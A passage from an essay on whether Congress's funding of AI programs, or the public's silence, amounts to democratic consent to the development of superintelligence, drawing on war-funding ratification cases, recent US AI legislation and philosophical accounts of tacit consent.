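The bombing of Cambodia shows how far legal approval can be from endorsement. In June 1973 Congress passed an immediate end to funding for the bombing, and Nixon vetoed it. They compromised on a cutoff of August 15. Senator Thomas Eagleton later wrote that neither Congress nor the public had wanted the bombing to continue, yet Congress had authorized "a forty-five day war". An appeals court indicated that it would have read the compromise as approval if it had been able to decide the question. That may well be correct legally, but it would be odd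 to call the compromise an endorsement.

### Whether Congress could see what it was paying for

The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely offered a simpler test in *War and Responsibility* (1993), which the Office of Legal Counsel quotes at length. Under his test, funding a program authorizes it if the program was conspicuous, as the Vietnam War plainly was, but not if Congress had no reason to know what the program was about because the money was buried in a larger bill. Ely thought conspicuous funding could even be unusually good evidence of approval, because Congress typically acts twice, first authorizing an expenditure and then appropriating the money.

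He also answered the argument from pity. Members who feared for the soldiers could have voted to cut off the war gradually and pay to protect the troops while they withdrew. Congress has set partial limits on military spending at other times. In 1971 it barred the use of funds to send American ground troops into Cambodia, and in 1993 it limited spending in Somalia after March 1994 to protecting Americans and keeping some advisers there.

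This weakens the strait-jacket argument but doesn't refute it, because a phase-out has to become law, and a president who wants to continue the war can veto it, as Nixon did in 1973. Members can then withhold all the money, but Wyzanski thought decent people would refuse to do that.

Ely's test also works best when Congress pays for the same thing the executive later claims it approved. Members who voted money for "military activities in southeast Asia" knew they were funding a war, and the dispute was about whether they had authorized it. In Endo's case, Congress knew about the relocation program and had received reports describing the rules for leaving the camps, but it hadn't approved the detention of loyal citizens. A vote to fund a well-known program may not plainly cover a particular power within it.

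### The War Powers Resolution and Kosovo

Congress tried to settle whether funding counts as approval for future wars in the War Powers Resolution, which it passed over Nixon's veto in November 1973. The Resolution generally requires a president to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress authorizes them or extends the deadline. Under section 8(a)(1), nobody may infer authority for hostilities from any law, including an appropriation, unless the law specifically authorizes them and states that it is meant as authorization under the Resolution. A Senate committee explained that it wanted this rule to counteract *Orlando*.

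This section of the Resolution is a clear-statement rule, which means a power exists only if a statute grants it in plain words. It also shifts the burden to the president, who must get Congress's approval to continue a war. Under *Orlando*, members who disliked a war had to find a way to stop funding it. The section covers only armed conflict, so it doesn't directly govern funding for AI.

The hardest test of the rule came in 1999. On 24 March President Clinton began air strikes on Yugoslavia as part of a NATO campaign to protect ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, and the 60 days were due to run out on 25 May. On 28 April the House voted against ordering a withdrawal and against declaring war. It voted 249 to 180 to block money for ground troops without specific authorization. A resolution to authorize the air strikes then failed on a tie, 213 to 213.

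The president had meanwhile asked for about $6 billion for the campaign and for refugees. On 18 May the House passed an emergency spending bill with over $5 billion for Kosovo, by 269 to 158, and the Senate passed it two days later, by 64 to 36. The law didn't mention the War Powers Resolution, and the bombing continued past the deadline.

In May 1999, the Office of Legal Counsel advised that a spending law had authorized the military campaign in Kosovo to continue, and it published its reasons in 2000. It reasoned that the Constitution lets Congress approve a war by funding it, and that one Congress cannot take a constitutional power away from the next by ordinary statute. Section 8(a)(1) of the War Powers Resolution would therefore be unconstitutional if it stopped a later Congress from authorizing a war without using certain "magical passwords". The office instead read the section as a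 background principle. If a spending law is ambiguous, the section is a reason to conclude that Congress didn't authorize a war, but the section doesn't override a later Congress's clear intention to authorize one.

The office found several signs that Congress intended the funding to let the bombing continue. The administration had requested money to keep bombing until the end of September. The law required the president to report on the operation up to 30 days after enactment, which would have been pointless if the planes had to stop within four days. Supporters and opponents alike had warned that funding would let the campaign go on. Representative Ron Paul, who opposed both the bill and the war, told colleagues that "funding is an endorsement of the war". The office also thought that pity for the troops was a weaker reason to vote for funding than it had been in Vietnam, because American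 pilots were in danger only during each flight and stopping would not have stranded an army.

I find the constitutional argument stronger than the reading of this particular vote. At least 56 of the members who voted for the bill had not voted to authorize the air strikes three weeks earlier. Some may have changed their minds about the war, and others may have wanted to support the military whatever they thought of Clinton's policy. The bill also gave them other reasons to vote yes, since it had started out as hurricane relief for Central America and contained billions for other military needs. Representative Porter Goss said of an earlier version that the debate was "not about policy" but about money. The office called the April votes ambiguous, since the House had also refused to order a withdrawal. That is fair, but members who reject both withdrawal and authorization haven't obviously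 decided anything.

The office relied heavily on Ely, but he was also more cautious. He thought that while the Resolution stood, an appropriation that didn't mention it could authorize a war only in "extreme circumstances". The office was advising an administration that wanted to keep bombing, and no court reviewed its advice. When 31 members of Congress sued, judges dismissed the case because the members lacked standing, the right to bring a suit.

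### Four tests for a spending vote

These cases suggest four things to check before treating a vote for money as approval of what the money supports:

1. Notice: members knew, or could easily have learned, what the executive was doing.
2. Specificity: the spending law plainly covers the particular power or project that someone claims it approved.
3. Freedom to vote no: members could have refused the money without abandoning people who were already in danger.
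4. A separable choice: members could vote on the item without also giving up other things they wanted, such as hurricane relief.

The requirements of notice and specificity come from the law, although courts apply them more strictly when a citizen's liberty or an existing statute is at stake. Freedom to vote no and a separable choice are my synthesis, and courts require neither. The soldiers who argued that Congress had no free choice lost, and the two judges who later accepted a similar argument dismissed the case on other grounds. Government lawyers treat a single-purpose bill as better evidence of approval, although a provision in a huge bill is just as much a law.

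A court can stop at notice and specificity because it only has to decide whether an official had the power to act. Someone who cites a spending vote as the public's decision to run a risk needs all four conditions, because a legislator who can't refuse an item, or can't refuse it without losing ten others, hasn't really decided on it. In each of these cases, Congress was paying for something the government itself was doing. If Congress pays an agency to use a company's AI model, it may ratify the agency's decision to use it, but these cases don't show that Congress also approved whatever the company plans to build next.

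## What Congress has funded, enacted and refused on AI

Congress has voted for AI programs several times since 2020, usually inside a much larger bill. The broadest measure was the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which required federal agencies to coordinate their AI research and the Energy Department to run its own research program. It authorized about $4.8 billion over five years for the National Science Foundation, $1.2 billion for the Energy Department and $390 million for the government's standards agency. An authorization only permits later spending, so the agencies still needed appropriations. The first purpose Congress gave for the initiative was "continued United States leadership" in AI research and development.

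The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 is probably the closest Congress has come to adopting AI leadership as a national goal. But it passed as part of the defense bill for fiscal 2021, and hardly anyone was fighting over AI. Trump vetoed the bill, partly because it left in place a law that shields websites from lawsuits over their users' posts, and partly because it would rename army bases that honored Confederates. The House overrode him by 322 to 87 on 28 December 2020, and the Senate by 81 to 13 on New Year's Day. The veto therefore doesn't show that Trump opposed AI leadership, and the override is little better as evidence that the 322 House members were voting for it.

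### Money for "self-improving" models

In July 2025 Congress directly funded AI models in a budget reconciliation bill, a type of bill the Senate can pass by simple majority. The bill was mostly about taxes, health care and immigration enforcement. It passed the Senate 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie, and the House 218 to 214.

Section 50404 gave the Energy Department $150 million for "transformational" AI models. The department's national laboratories were to work with industry to prepare their scientific data for AI and to start "seed efforts for self-improving artificial intelligence models for science and engineering". Scientists would get the models through an "American science cloud", a shared computing system. The same law gave $115 million to the agency that maintains nuclear weapons, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* by the Institute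 for Progress, a think tank.

The term "self-improving" is the best starting point for arguing that Congress voted in favor of superintelligence, because many researchers expect that AI systems would reach it by helping to build better AI systems. But Congress did not define the term, which arguably covers a model that retrains itself on each day's laboratory results and might also cover something much more ambitious. Congress also limited the work to science and engineering and called it a seed effort. The term therefore supports a claim that Congress let the Energy Department explore self-improving models, but not that Congress wanted a general system to improve itself without limit.

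### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 mentions AGI. The House passed it 312 to 112 and the Senate 77 to 20, and Trump signed it on 18 December 2025. Section 1535, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), required the secretary of defense to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it.

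The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", and for reducing their risks. It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and consider how humans could override AI that the military uses. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The section expires at the end of 2027.

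Congress asked the Pentagon to plan for using AGI if it arrives, which is different from deciding that it should be built. Section 1535 doesn't fund or authorize building AGI, and it defines "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. Still, a defender of implied approval can fairly say that Congress wasn't treating AGI only as a threat, since members presumably thought that somebody might build it and that the military might want it.

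### Where the Genesis Mission gets its money

In the November 2025 order that created the Genesis Mission for AI-driven science, the White House (2025) told the energy secretary to set priorities and combine the department's resources "as appropriate and authorized by law". The department therefore had to use money that Congress had already given it.

A few weeks later the department announced $320 million for AI projects, largely at national laboratories (Zhang 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). Section 50404 provided $150 million, so at least $170 million must have come from elsewhere. According to IFP, most of the money for Genesis comes from the department's regular annual budget, and some comes from funds that laboratories can spend on research they choose.

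In January 2026, Congress passed the Energy Department's regular budget for fiscal 2026 in a package of three spending bills, by 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate. The department's Office of Science, its main sponsor of basic research, got $8.4 billion. Members voted about two months after Trump announced Genesis, so they knew or could easily have learned that some of this money would pay for it.

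The fiscal 2027 budget was a more direct test. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support Genesis. The House Appropriations Committee approved its energy bill by 34 to 25 on 20 May 2026 (*Committee Approves FY27 Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill did not fund the new office, as the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) confirms, citing the appropriators' report, House Report 119-667.

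The committee was mainly refusing to let the Department of Energy reorganize itself, so it would be misleading to say that it refused $1.2 billion for AI. The White House had planned to take that money out of the Office of Science, whose budget would have fallen to $7.1 billion. The committee instead gave the Office of Science $8.5 billion and raised its advanced computing program by $59 million over the 2026 level. It also turned down a proposed fusion office and most of the other new accounts, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept of Energy Funding Bill*.

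The House Appropriations Committee's Republican majority supported Genesis. The committee's *FY27 Energy Water Bill Summary* lists "furthering" Trump's order among the bill's merits. Kuo (2026), in *Inside (the Beltway) Scoop*, a newsletter for a federation of biology societies, reports that the committee strongly supported the goals of Genesis but told the department to keep Genesis projects within "the original purpose and intent" of the programs that fund them. Villafranca (2026), in *FY2027 Appropriations Update*, reports that the committee also wanted more detail on costs and infrastructure.

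The instruction about purposes mostly repeats existing law, under which agencies may spend appropriated money only on the purposes Congress provided it for. But it shows that appropriators did not see their support for Genesis as permission for the department to spend research money on anything it called Genesis. Neither the instruction nor the praise is law, just as the committee reports in the snail darter case were not. The 34 to 25 vote is also weak evidence of how members viewed Genesis, since Kuo describes Democrats objecting to household costs, cuts to non-defense programs and a lack of transparency about spending, not to Genesis.

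By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted a full energy budget for 2027. On 1 September the House cleared a stopgap to fund the government until 11 December (SpacePolicyOnline, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026), and the Energy Department has been running at 2026 funding levels. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a draft energy bill on 12 November that would cap funding for Genesis-related work in three offices at a total of about $467.8 million (FedScoop, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

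FedScoop also reports that both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion office, but the Senate's rejection was only in a committee draft. By late November the full Senate had passed none of the twelve regular spending bills, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported on 3 December that the White House was already preparing for another stopgap spending bill, to last until 31 March.

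The executive branch has announced much more money for Genesis than Congress has voted. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) counted commitments from several agencies, and companies have pledged a further $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. But Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs Genesis, told FedScoop that it can't reach the intended scale "without Congress making it their own", which suggests he thinks Congress has not yet done so.

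### The moratorium that almost everyone voted to remove

The fight over state AI laws shows how much a separate vote can matter. On 22 May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass its version of the reconciliation bill, which included the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had.

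On 1 July senators voted on the moratorium by itself and removed it by 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise fell apart. In the House, 215 representatives had accepted the moratorium as part of a package. Treating their votes as considered approval of it would have been wrong for at least one of them, Greene, whose vote alone was enough to decide the House result.

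Republican leaders tried again that autumn to override state AI laws, this time through the defense bill, but left the measure out of the final text. The House passed that bill on 10 December, and Trump signed executive order 14365 the next day. He created a task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered most burdensome, and asked advisers to draft a federal law to override them, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. Because Congress had declined to displace state laws, he relied on persuasion and on the lawyers and grants he already controlled. The order is good evidence of what Trump wanted, but not that Congress agreed, since Congress had so recently left the policy out of the defense bill.

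### Bills still waiting for a vote

Congress may yet pass general rules for frontier AI. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which covered subjects ranging from research funding and cybersecurity to teacher training. The draft would have needed to go through as many as eight committees, so they split it up. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

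The rules for the most powerful systems went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Besides its transparency, audit and reporting rules, the original bill would make developers plan for severe risks and would, for three years, override state laws on how companies build AI models. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill that could get a floor vote in December.

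Lau and colleagues reported that Trahan might go ahead with her rewritten version without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. In 2025 Congress funded early work on self-improving models for science, and some members now want audits of how companies use AI to improve their own models.

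Neither the FRONTIER Act nor its companions appear to have had a floor vote by early December. In September, Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked the Speaker of the House to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Members can't call a vote whenever they like, so the delay doesn't show that most of them oppose rules for frontier AI or are content without them.

The administration has also asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The request is part of a proposed $350 billion defense reconciliation package. It is for far more than the $150 million in section 50404, but a request to Congress doesn't show that Congress approves of the purpose.

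### How the enacted laws do on the four tests

The table applies the tests of notice, specificity, freedom to vote no and separable choice to the laws that Congress has passed.

| Act | Notice | What it plainly covers | Freedom to vote no | Separable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Yes; it had its own division of the bill | Federal AI research and coordination | Mostly; the bill also covered military pay | No; part of a defense bill |
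| Reconciliation law of July 2025, section 50404 | Doubtful; a short section of a huge bill | Preparing scientific data and early work on AI models for science | Yes | No; bundled with taxes and health care |
| Defense act of December 2025, section 1535 | Doubtful; one of hundreds of sections | A Pentagon committee to study advanced AI, including AGI | Mostly; the bill also covered military pay | No; part of a defense bill |
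| Energy appropriations of January 2026 | Yes; Genesis was already public | Energy research programs, some of which help pay for Genesis | Yes | No; part of a three-bill package |
| Stopgap of September 2026 | Yes | Existing programs at roughly their 2026 levels | Yes, though a shutdown would have followed if it had failed | No; it funded the whole government |

Members of Congress are freer to vote against AI spending than against war funding, because rejecting a data project would not strand any soldiers. But these laws consistently failed to give members a separate choice on AI, and the moratorium shows that this is more than a technicality. Courts don't require a separate choice, so the laws could still count legally as ratification, depending on what the executive claims they ratified.

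### Whether Congress ratified the Genesis Mission

Some of Genesis didn't need ratifying because Congress had already authorized it. Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-organization* (2025) argues that section 50404 authorized the project, which is right about its core. Congress voted for laboratory data, AI models for science and a science cloud more than four months before Trump named his program. The National AI Initiative Act had also required the department to run an AI research program in 2020. If someone sued over an ordinary Genesis research grant, the government could cite these statutes and would probably not need to argue that Congress had approved the order afterwards.

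The January 2026 appropriation strengthens the government's position where these statutes are unclear. Congress knew about Genesis and funded the programs the department was drawing on. *Fleming*, the price-control case, was similar, but there Congress had cited the president's order in the appropriation itself. General funding for the Office of Science is weaker evidence that Congress approved everything in the Genesis order.

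Congress could have removed doubt about its support for the order most directly by passing a bill to make it law. The American Institute of Physics' *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act* (2025) describes such a bill, which would give the order "the force and effect of law". The bill had two co-sponsors, both Republicans, and by January 2026 it had not advanced beyond introduction. This doesn't prove that Congress had withheld approval, since the sponsors may only have wanted to stop a later president from rescinding the order.

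In April 2026, some members of Congress told the energy secretary that Genesis "will have societal impacts at the scale of the industrial revolution" (Office of Rep. Wittman, *Letter to Secretary Wright in Support of the Genesis Mission*, 2026). This goes much further than anything Congress has put in a law, and is very close to the definition of transformative AI. If Congress had included this sentence in an appropriation for Genesis, one could seriously argue that it had knowingly voted for transformative AI, but the members who signed the letter spoke only for themselves.

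Congress authorized the core of Genesis in advance and has probably accepted that the department may run it through existing research programs. It has not approved the proposed $1.2 billion office. If it enacts the Senate's draft and names Genesis in the law, the case that Congress has ratified the program will be much stronger. The draft limits the program's funding, but Congress would still be accepting the program by setting that limit.

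### Why the doctrine fits a private superintelligence badly

A company training a superintelligence could answer critics who say that nobody agreed to this by pointing out that Congress has funded AI research, ordered the Pentagon to prepare for AGI and paid for a program in which the company takes part. This scenario is plausible because Hill Heat lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the corporate collaborators on one such program, Genesis. Would these acts mean that Congress had ratified the company's project?

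In the ratification cases, someone challenged a government official's power to act, and Congress could supply any authority the official lacked. A company that trains a model on its own computers isn't claiming government power. It may generally do what the law doesn't forbid, so there is no missing authority for Congress to supply through ratification.

The company can't use a spending vote as proof that the public's representatives approved of superintelligence. But its critics can't say that it is acting without authority in the way that Truman did when he seized the steel mills. An official needs legal power to act, but a private company's act doesn't become unlawful just because Congress hasn't voted for it.

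The doctrine applies when the government helps a company. If the Energy Department gave the company laboratory data to train a scientific model, section 50404 would be good evidence that Congress had let the department share the data, but not that Congress had approved whatever the company built from it. Even on the most generous reading, the words "self-improving artificial intelligence models for science and engineering" describe a program for an agency to run and do not give companies a right they could claim.

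American law sometimes protects a company from liability because the government approved its product, but the conditions are strict. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court protected makers of military equipment from some lawsuits over defective designs. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have met them, and the maker must have warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government didn't. A company building superintelligence for its own purposes would have no government specifications to cite. Even a successful defense would only protect the company from a lawsuit. It wouldn't show that the public had chosen to bear the risk.

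Congress has put its authority behind a private technology before. In 1954 it allowed companies to own nuclear reactors under federal licenses, and in 1957 it limited their liability for accidents. Members who voted for those laws knew they were letting private firms do something dangerous and deciding who would pay for accidents. Congress has passed no such law for superintelligence. A defender of the AI race could concede that Congress never ratified it and argue instead that Congress has watched the companies for years and chosen not to stop them, but that argument relies on Congress's inaction rather than its votes.

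## The view that silence is consent

A defender of the AI race can argue that if people know about something, benefit from it and could stop it but don't, it is fair to conclude that they have agreed to it. The companies announce their aims in public, the White House publishes its orders and plans, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. Congress hasn't voted to authorize superintelligence, but it hasn't stopped anyone from pursuing it either, and its members have had a proposal to ban the work since September. In the basement example, the neighbors have heard the drill for months, they know which door to knock on, and some of them already keep their bicycles in the finished part.

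Philosophers call this tacit consent, which people give by conduct or silence that everyone understands to express agreement. Two recent defenses make the idea more plausible. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that evidence can rebut, so silence would put the burden of proof on critics. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defines it as the absence of active dissent, dropping the old idea that people consent to a government by living under it.

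Cíbik and Davis both write about the authority of states, but a defender of the AI race could borrow from either. Cíbik's definition would be risky because there is plenty of active dissent about AI. More than 100 House Democrats asked for a vote on safeguards in September, Sanders and Casar proposed their ban, and people have also objected in polls and local ballots. Davis's presumption is safer, but the defender still has to explain why silence about AI would be evidence of consent.

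### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) contains the best-known version of the argument. Locke held that nobody can come under a government's power without consenting to it, so he had to explain why people who had never sworn or signed anything still had to obey the law. He answered that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws. Owning land there is enough, as is lodging for a week or "barely travelling freely on the highway".

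Almost everyone consents in this sense, but not to very much. A traveler has to obey the laws while she is in the country, and her obligation ends when she leaves. Locke added that living quietly under a country's laws doesn't make someone a member of its society, because membership takes an explicit promise. On his account, a driver on an American highway has agreed to obey American law, including any law about AI, but she hasn't approved the president's AI policy or given a company the right to put her at risk.

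Locke also thought that people who form a political community agree to let the majority decide for everyone. If Congress voted to pursue superintelligence, a Lockean could argue that the decision bound the losing side too. This argument doesn't apply to silence, because it requires an actual decision.

David Hume thought Locke's tacit consent was mostly a fiction. He argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a person can consent by staying in a country only if he believes the matter depends on his choice. Most people think they were born owing allegiance to their government, so they don't see themselves as choosing anything. And a poor laborer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages can't easily leave. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. We can't say the man freely accepts the captain's authority by staying aboard, since to leave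 he would have to "leap into the ocean, and perish."

The case for inferring consent is even weaker for the AI race than for a government's laws. An emigrant can escape those laws, but moving from Ohio to Portugal wouldn't protect someone from a superintelligence that its developers couldn't control.

Hume's point about belief also applies to AI. Officials and executives often describe AI as a race that will go on whatever any one country does. People who accept this will see no point in objecting, so their silence may only show that they feel they have no choice. A government that tells the public AI is inevitable can't easily treat their silence as permission.

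### When silence counts

Silence can be genuine consent. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, gives the example of a company chairman who tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of the usual Thursday, and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks. By staying silent, the board members give him the right to move the meeting and take on an obligation to turn up on Tuesday.

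Simmons set five conditions for treating silence this way:

1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows it.
2. The person has a reasonable period in which to object and knows how to do so.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. The way of objecting is reasonable and fairly easy.
5. Objecting won't have extremely bad consequences for the person who does it.

Simmons's chairman couldn't claim consent if objectors had to cut off an arm or perform a perfect back handspring to signal their objection, but he could if they kept quiet only because they were nervous about speaking to him. Simmons asked whether people owe obedience to their governments, and he concluded that very few have consented even to that. But his conditions apply to silence in general, so they can also help us judge whether silence about AI is consent.

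Ordinary citizens in a democracy do well on the last two conditions. An American can easily write to a senator, join a protest or post a complaint about OpenAI, and the government won't imprison her for it. Hume's laborer, by contrast, could object only by leaving his country.

The problem with this view is that nobody has asked citizens whether they consent to the AI race. Most of them know that companies are building powerful AI, but knowing about it is different from being asked to agree to it. There is also no deadline after which their silence would count as consent, because citizens who don't object at one election can object at the next.

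The nearest thing to the chairman's question came in early 2025, when the White House invited public comments on its planned AI Action Plan by a March deadline and received over 10,000. People had a known way to respond and a fixed period in which to do it. But the White House asked which policies would best keep America ahead in AI, not whether companies should build superintelligence, and most Americans probably never heard about the request. Those who did could reasonably have thought they would lose nothing by staying silent.

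### What a chatbot user agrees to

Users seem more likely to have consented than citizens in general, because they have done something. When someone opens an account with a chatbot company, the company asks her to accept its terms. She knows she is being asked, can see how to decline, and can usually do so without losing much, unless her employer requires her to use the product. If she accepts, she has really consented, and showing this doesn't require a theory of tacit consent.

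She has consented to the service on those terms. Simmons defines consent as giving someone else a right to act where normally only the person consenting is free to act. A user can let a company store her conversations because they are hers to share, but neither she nor a hundred million users together can give it permission to endanger her neighbors, who may never have used a chatbot.

A defender might answer that use implies consent to more than the terms mention. Simmons distinguishes acts that express consent from acts that merely "imply" it, and he describes three ways an act can imply it. In one, the act shows that the person would have agreed if asked. Some users probably would agree to superintelligence, but others want help with a cover letter and find the idea frightening. In another, the act would make no sense unless the person was prepared to agree. But someone can sensibly use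 a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet while hoping that the technology stops there.

Finally, an act might create an obligation in fairness, as though the person had consented. Someone who joins a baseball game should accept the umpire's decisions even if she never said she would. This is the defender's most promising argument, since users benefit from research that also leads toward more capable systems. But fairness requires users only to do their share in the arrangement they benefit from, which they do by following its rules and, in many cases, paying. It doesn't require them to support the company's next project, just as drivers can campaign for lower speed limits without cheating anyone.

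People who use something may not be consenting to its conditions, even when those conditions are posted. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, on a personal website, recounts the philosopher's example of a park with a notice saying that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. A visitor typically goes in to enjoy the park, not to take on an obligation. Raz holds that a person consents only if she believes she is changing what someone else may do. A company could try to meet this requirement by adding a sentence to its terms saying that users approve of its work on superintelligence. Few people would read it, and those who did might reasonably doubt that their approval gave the company any new right.

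Widespread daily use is still evidence that people find a product useful, and a legislator who wanted to ban current chatbots should take that seriously. Simmons calls this kind of approval an attitude and distinguishes it from the act of consenting. For example, a resident may be delighted with the new bicycle store without ever having agreed to let her neighbor dig another ten feet.

### What Congress's silence could mean

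Members of Congress know more than most citizens, and together they can stop the companies. They have held hearings on AI, written bills about it, and faced the question directly in the proposed ban on superintelligence. They know they can object by passing a law. They also have a deadline of sorts, because bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January.

Nobody has told members of Congress that letting a bill lapse would authorize what it was meant to prevent. Objecting is also much harder for Congress than for any one of its members. A senator can denounce superintelligence in a speech, but for Congress to forbid it, a bill has to get past a possible filibuster and a possible veto. That is much harder than raising a hand to object at a board meeting, especially when the president supports the AI race.

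American courts have nonetheless treated congressional silence as meaningful. In the leading case, *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), an engineering company claimed that Iran's atomic energy organization owed it about $3.4 million for studying sites for a nuclear power plant. The company sued and got a court order holding the property of some Iranian banks. In January 1981, Iran released the American diplomats it was holding hostage under an agreement that required the United States to end such lawsuits and send the claims to an international tribunal. President Reagan suspended the claims the next month, and the company argued that he had no power to do so.

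The U.S. Supreme Court found that a statute let the president cancel the company's hold on Iranian property. Although it found no statute that specifically let him suspend the claims, it held that he could do so in this case, partly because Congress had long acquiesced in such settlements. Presidents had made at least ten of them since 1952 without asking the Senate to approve a treaty. The justices relied on an earlier ruling that Congress is presumed to consent to a long-continued practice it has known about and accepted. They also noted that Congress had held hearings on the Iran agreement without passing even a resolution against it.

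Congress had done much more than stay quiet, however. In 1949 it set up a commission to distribute money from an agreement with Yugoslavia and from future settlements, and it later amended the law to deal with settlements with other countries. The Court treated this legislation as the best evidence of Congress's approval. It also wrote that past practice "does not, by itself, create power", and stressed that its decision was narrow.

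The closest parallel in AI would be for Congress to create an office to inspect companies' superintelligence projects and keep adjusting the office's powers as the projects grew. Congress has not done this, but if it had, one could argue that it had accepted the projects.

Courts also use congressional silence to interpret statutes. Immigration officials had long treated people who commuted to work from Mexico and Canada as returning residents. In *Saxbe v. Bustos* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court gave this reading great weight because Congress had considered the subject and left the practice alone. But a memo in the White House files of John Roberts, who later became chief justice, refers to "the offensive doctrine of legislative acquiescence" and objects to treating *Dames & Moore* as an example of it. The memo, now in the Reagan Library, emphasizes that the case was about presidential power,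 where Justice Jackson's framework from the steel seizure case makes Congress's attitude relevant.

*Saxbe* gives little support to the view that Congress has consented to the AI race by staying silent. In that case, officials had interpreted and applied an immigration law in the same way for years. No statute appears to say who may build superintelligence, so there is no official interpretation that Congress could have accepted through its silence.

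### Why legislators fail to act

Morrison (2013), in *The Sounds of Silence*, argues that courts should ignore congressional silence altogether when they decide what a president may do. He points out that the Supreme Court has used it both for and against presidents. In the steel seizure case, several justices counted Congress's decision not to give Truman the power to seize factories against him, while in *Dames & Moore* the justices counted Congress's failure to object in the president's favor.

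Congress has not passed a law authorizing superintelligence or one banning it. A critic can cite the lack of authorization to argue that Congress withheld permission, and a defender can cite the lack of a ban to argue that it gave permission. Congress's silence is no better evidence for one reading than for the other.

Morrison, who represented Jagdish Chadha in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), also makes a constitutional argument based on that case. The Supreme Court struck down a procedure that let a single chamber of Congress overturn an official's decision by a vote. Morrison reasons that if a vote by one chamber can't change the rights of people outside Congress, the absence of any vote can't either. This is persuasive about the legal effect of silence, but it doesn't show that silence is useless as evidence of what members think, which matters more for democratic endorsement.

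On that question, Morrison's practical objection is stronger. Congress can fail to act for many reasons, so the lack of a law doesn't show whether its members approve. Some members may welcome superintelligence. Others may think it's decades away, prefer to leave AI to the states, disagree about what to put in a bill, expect a veto, or be unable to get a bill to the floor.

Morrison notes that Congress almost never passes laws forbidding a president to do something, so the absence of a prohibition is unsurprising. This point applies less well to AI companies, because Congress regularly forbids private companies to do things, such as selling untested drugs or dumping waste in rivers. Its failure to restrict AI companies is therefore slightly better evidence that members see no urgent need to. But seeing no urgent need for restrictions is very different from deciding that the public should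 bear the risk.

### Whether a few years make a practice

Government would be very hard to run if nobody could ever infer approval from what people have long accepted. No country votes on every custom, and officials and citizens have to be able to rely on arrangements that everyone has lived with for generations. Hume made this argument even though he rejected tacit consent. He wrote that people are continually being born and dying, so stability requires each generation to conform to the constitution it finds.

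Hume thought that long practice gave rulers authority because society needs government and sudden changes of government are dangerous, not because it proved consent. People obey an old royal family because they think it already has a right to rule. A defender who relies on Hume therefore has to argue that the AI race has become part of the established order, instead of claiming that the public agreed to it.

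Government promotion of the AI race is very new for public silence to count as consent. Trump made AI dominance federal policy in January 2025, less than two years ago, and ChatGPT has been public for only four years. Hume imagined a usurper who had ruled for "ten or a dozen years" without a murmur, and denied that even this showed tacit consent. In *Dames & Moore*, the Court relied on a 1915 ruling about federal land, in which presidents had used the disputed power at least 252 times over many decades. Recent presidents' AI policies haven't been consistent either, since Trump reversed Biden's.

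A defender of this view could count from an earlier date, since the Pentagon has funded AI research since the 1960s, under presidents of both parties and with Congress's knowledge. That is a long practice, and it would be odd to claim that the government lacks authority to fund such research now. But the country has grown used to paying for research and getting better software, and it can't have grown used to superintelligence, which doesn't exist.

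The appeal to stability may favor the other side. Hume wrote that no individual is entitled to make "violent innovations", and he thought them dangerous even for a legislature. Transformative AI would be a violent innovation by most standards. A defender can reply that suddenly banning the AI products people already depend on would be disruptive too. That is a good argument for protecting existing products, and it gets stronger as more people depend on them, but it gives little support to building something far more powerful.

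### Consent that people can take back

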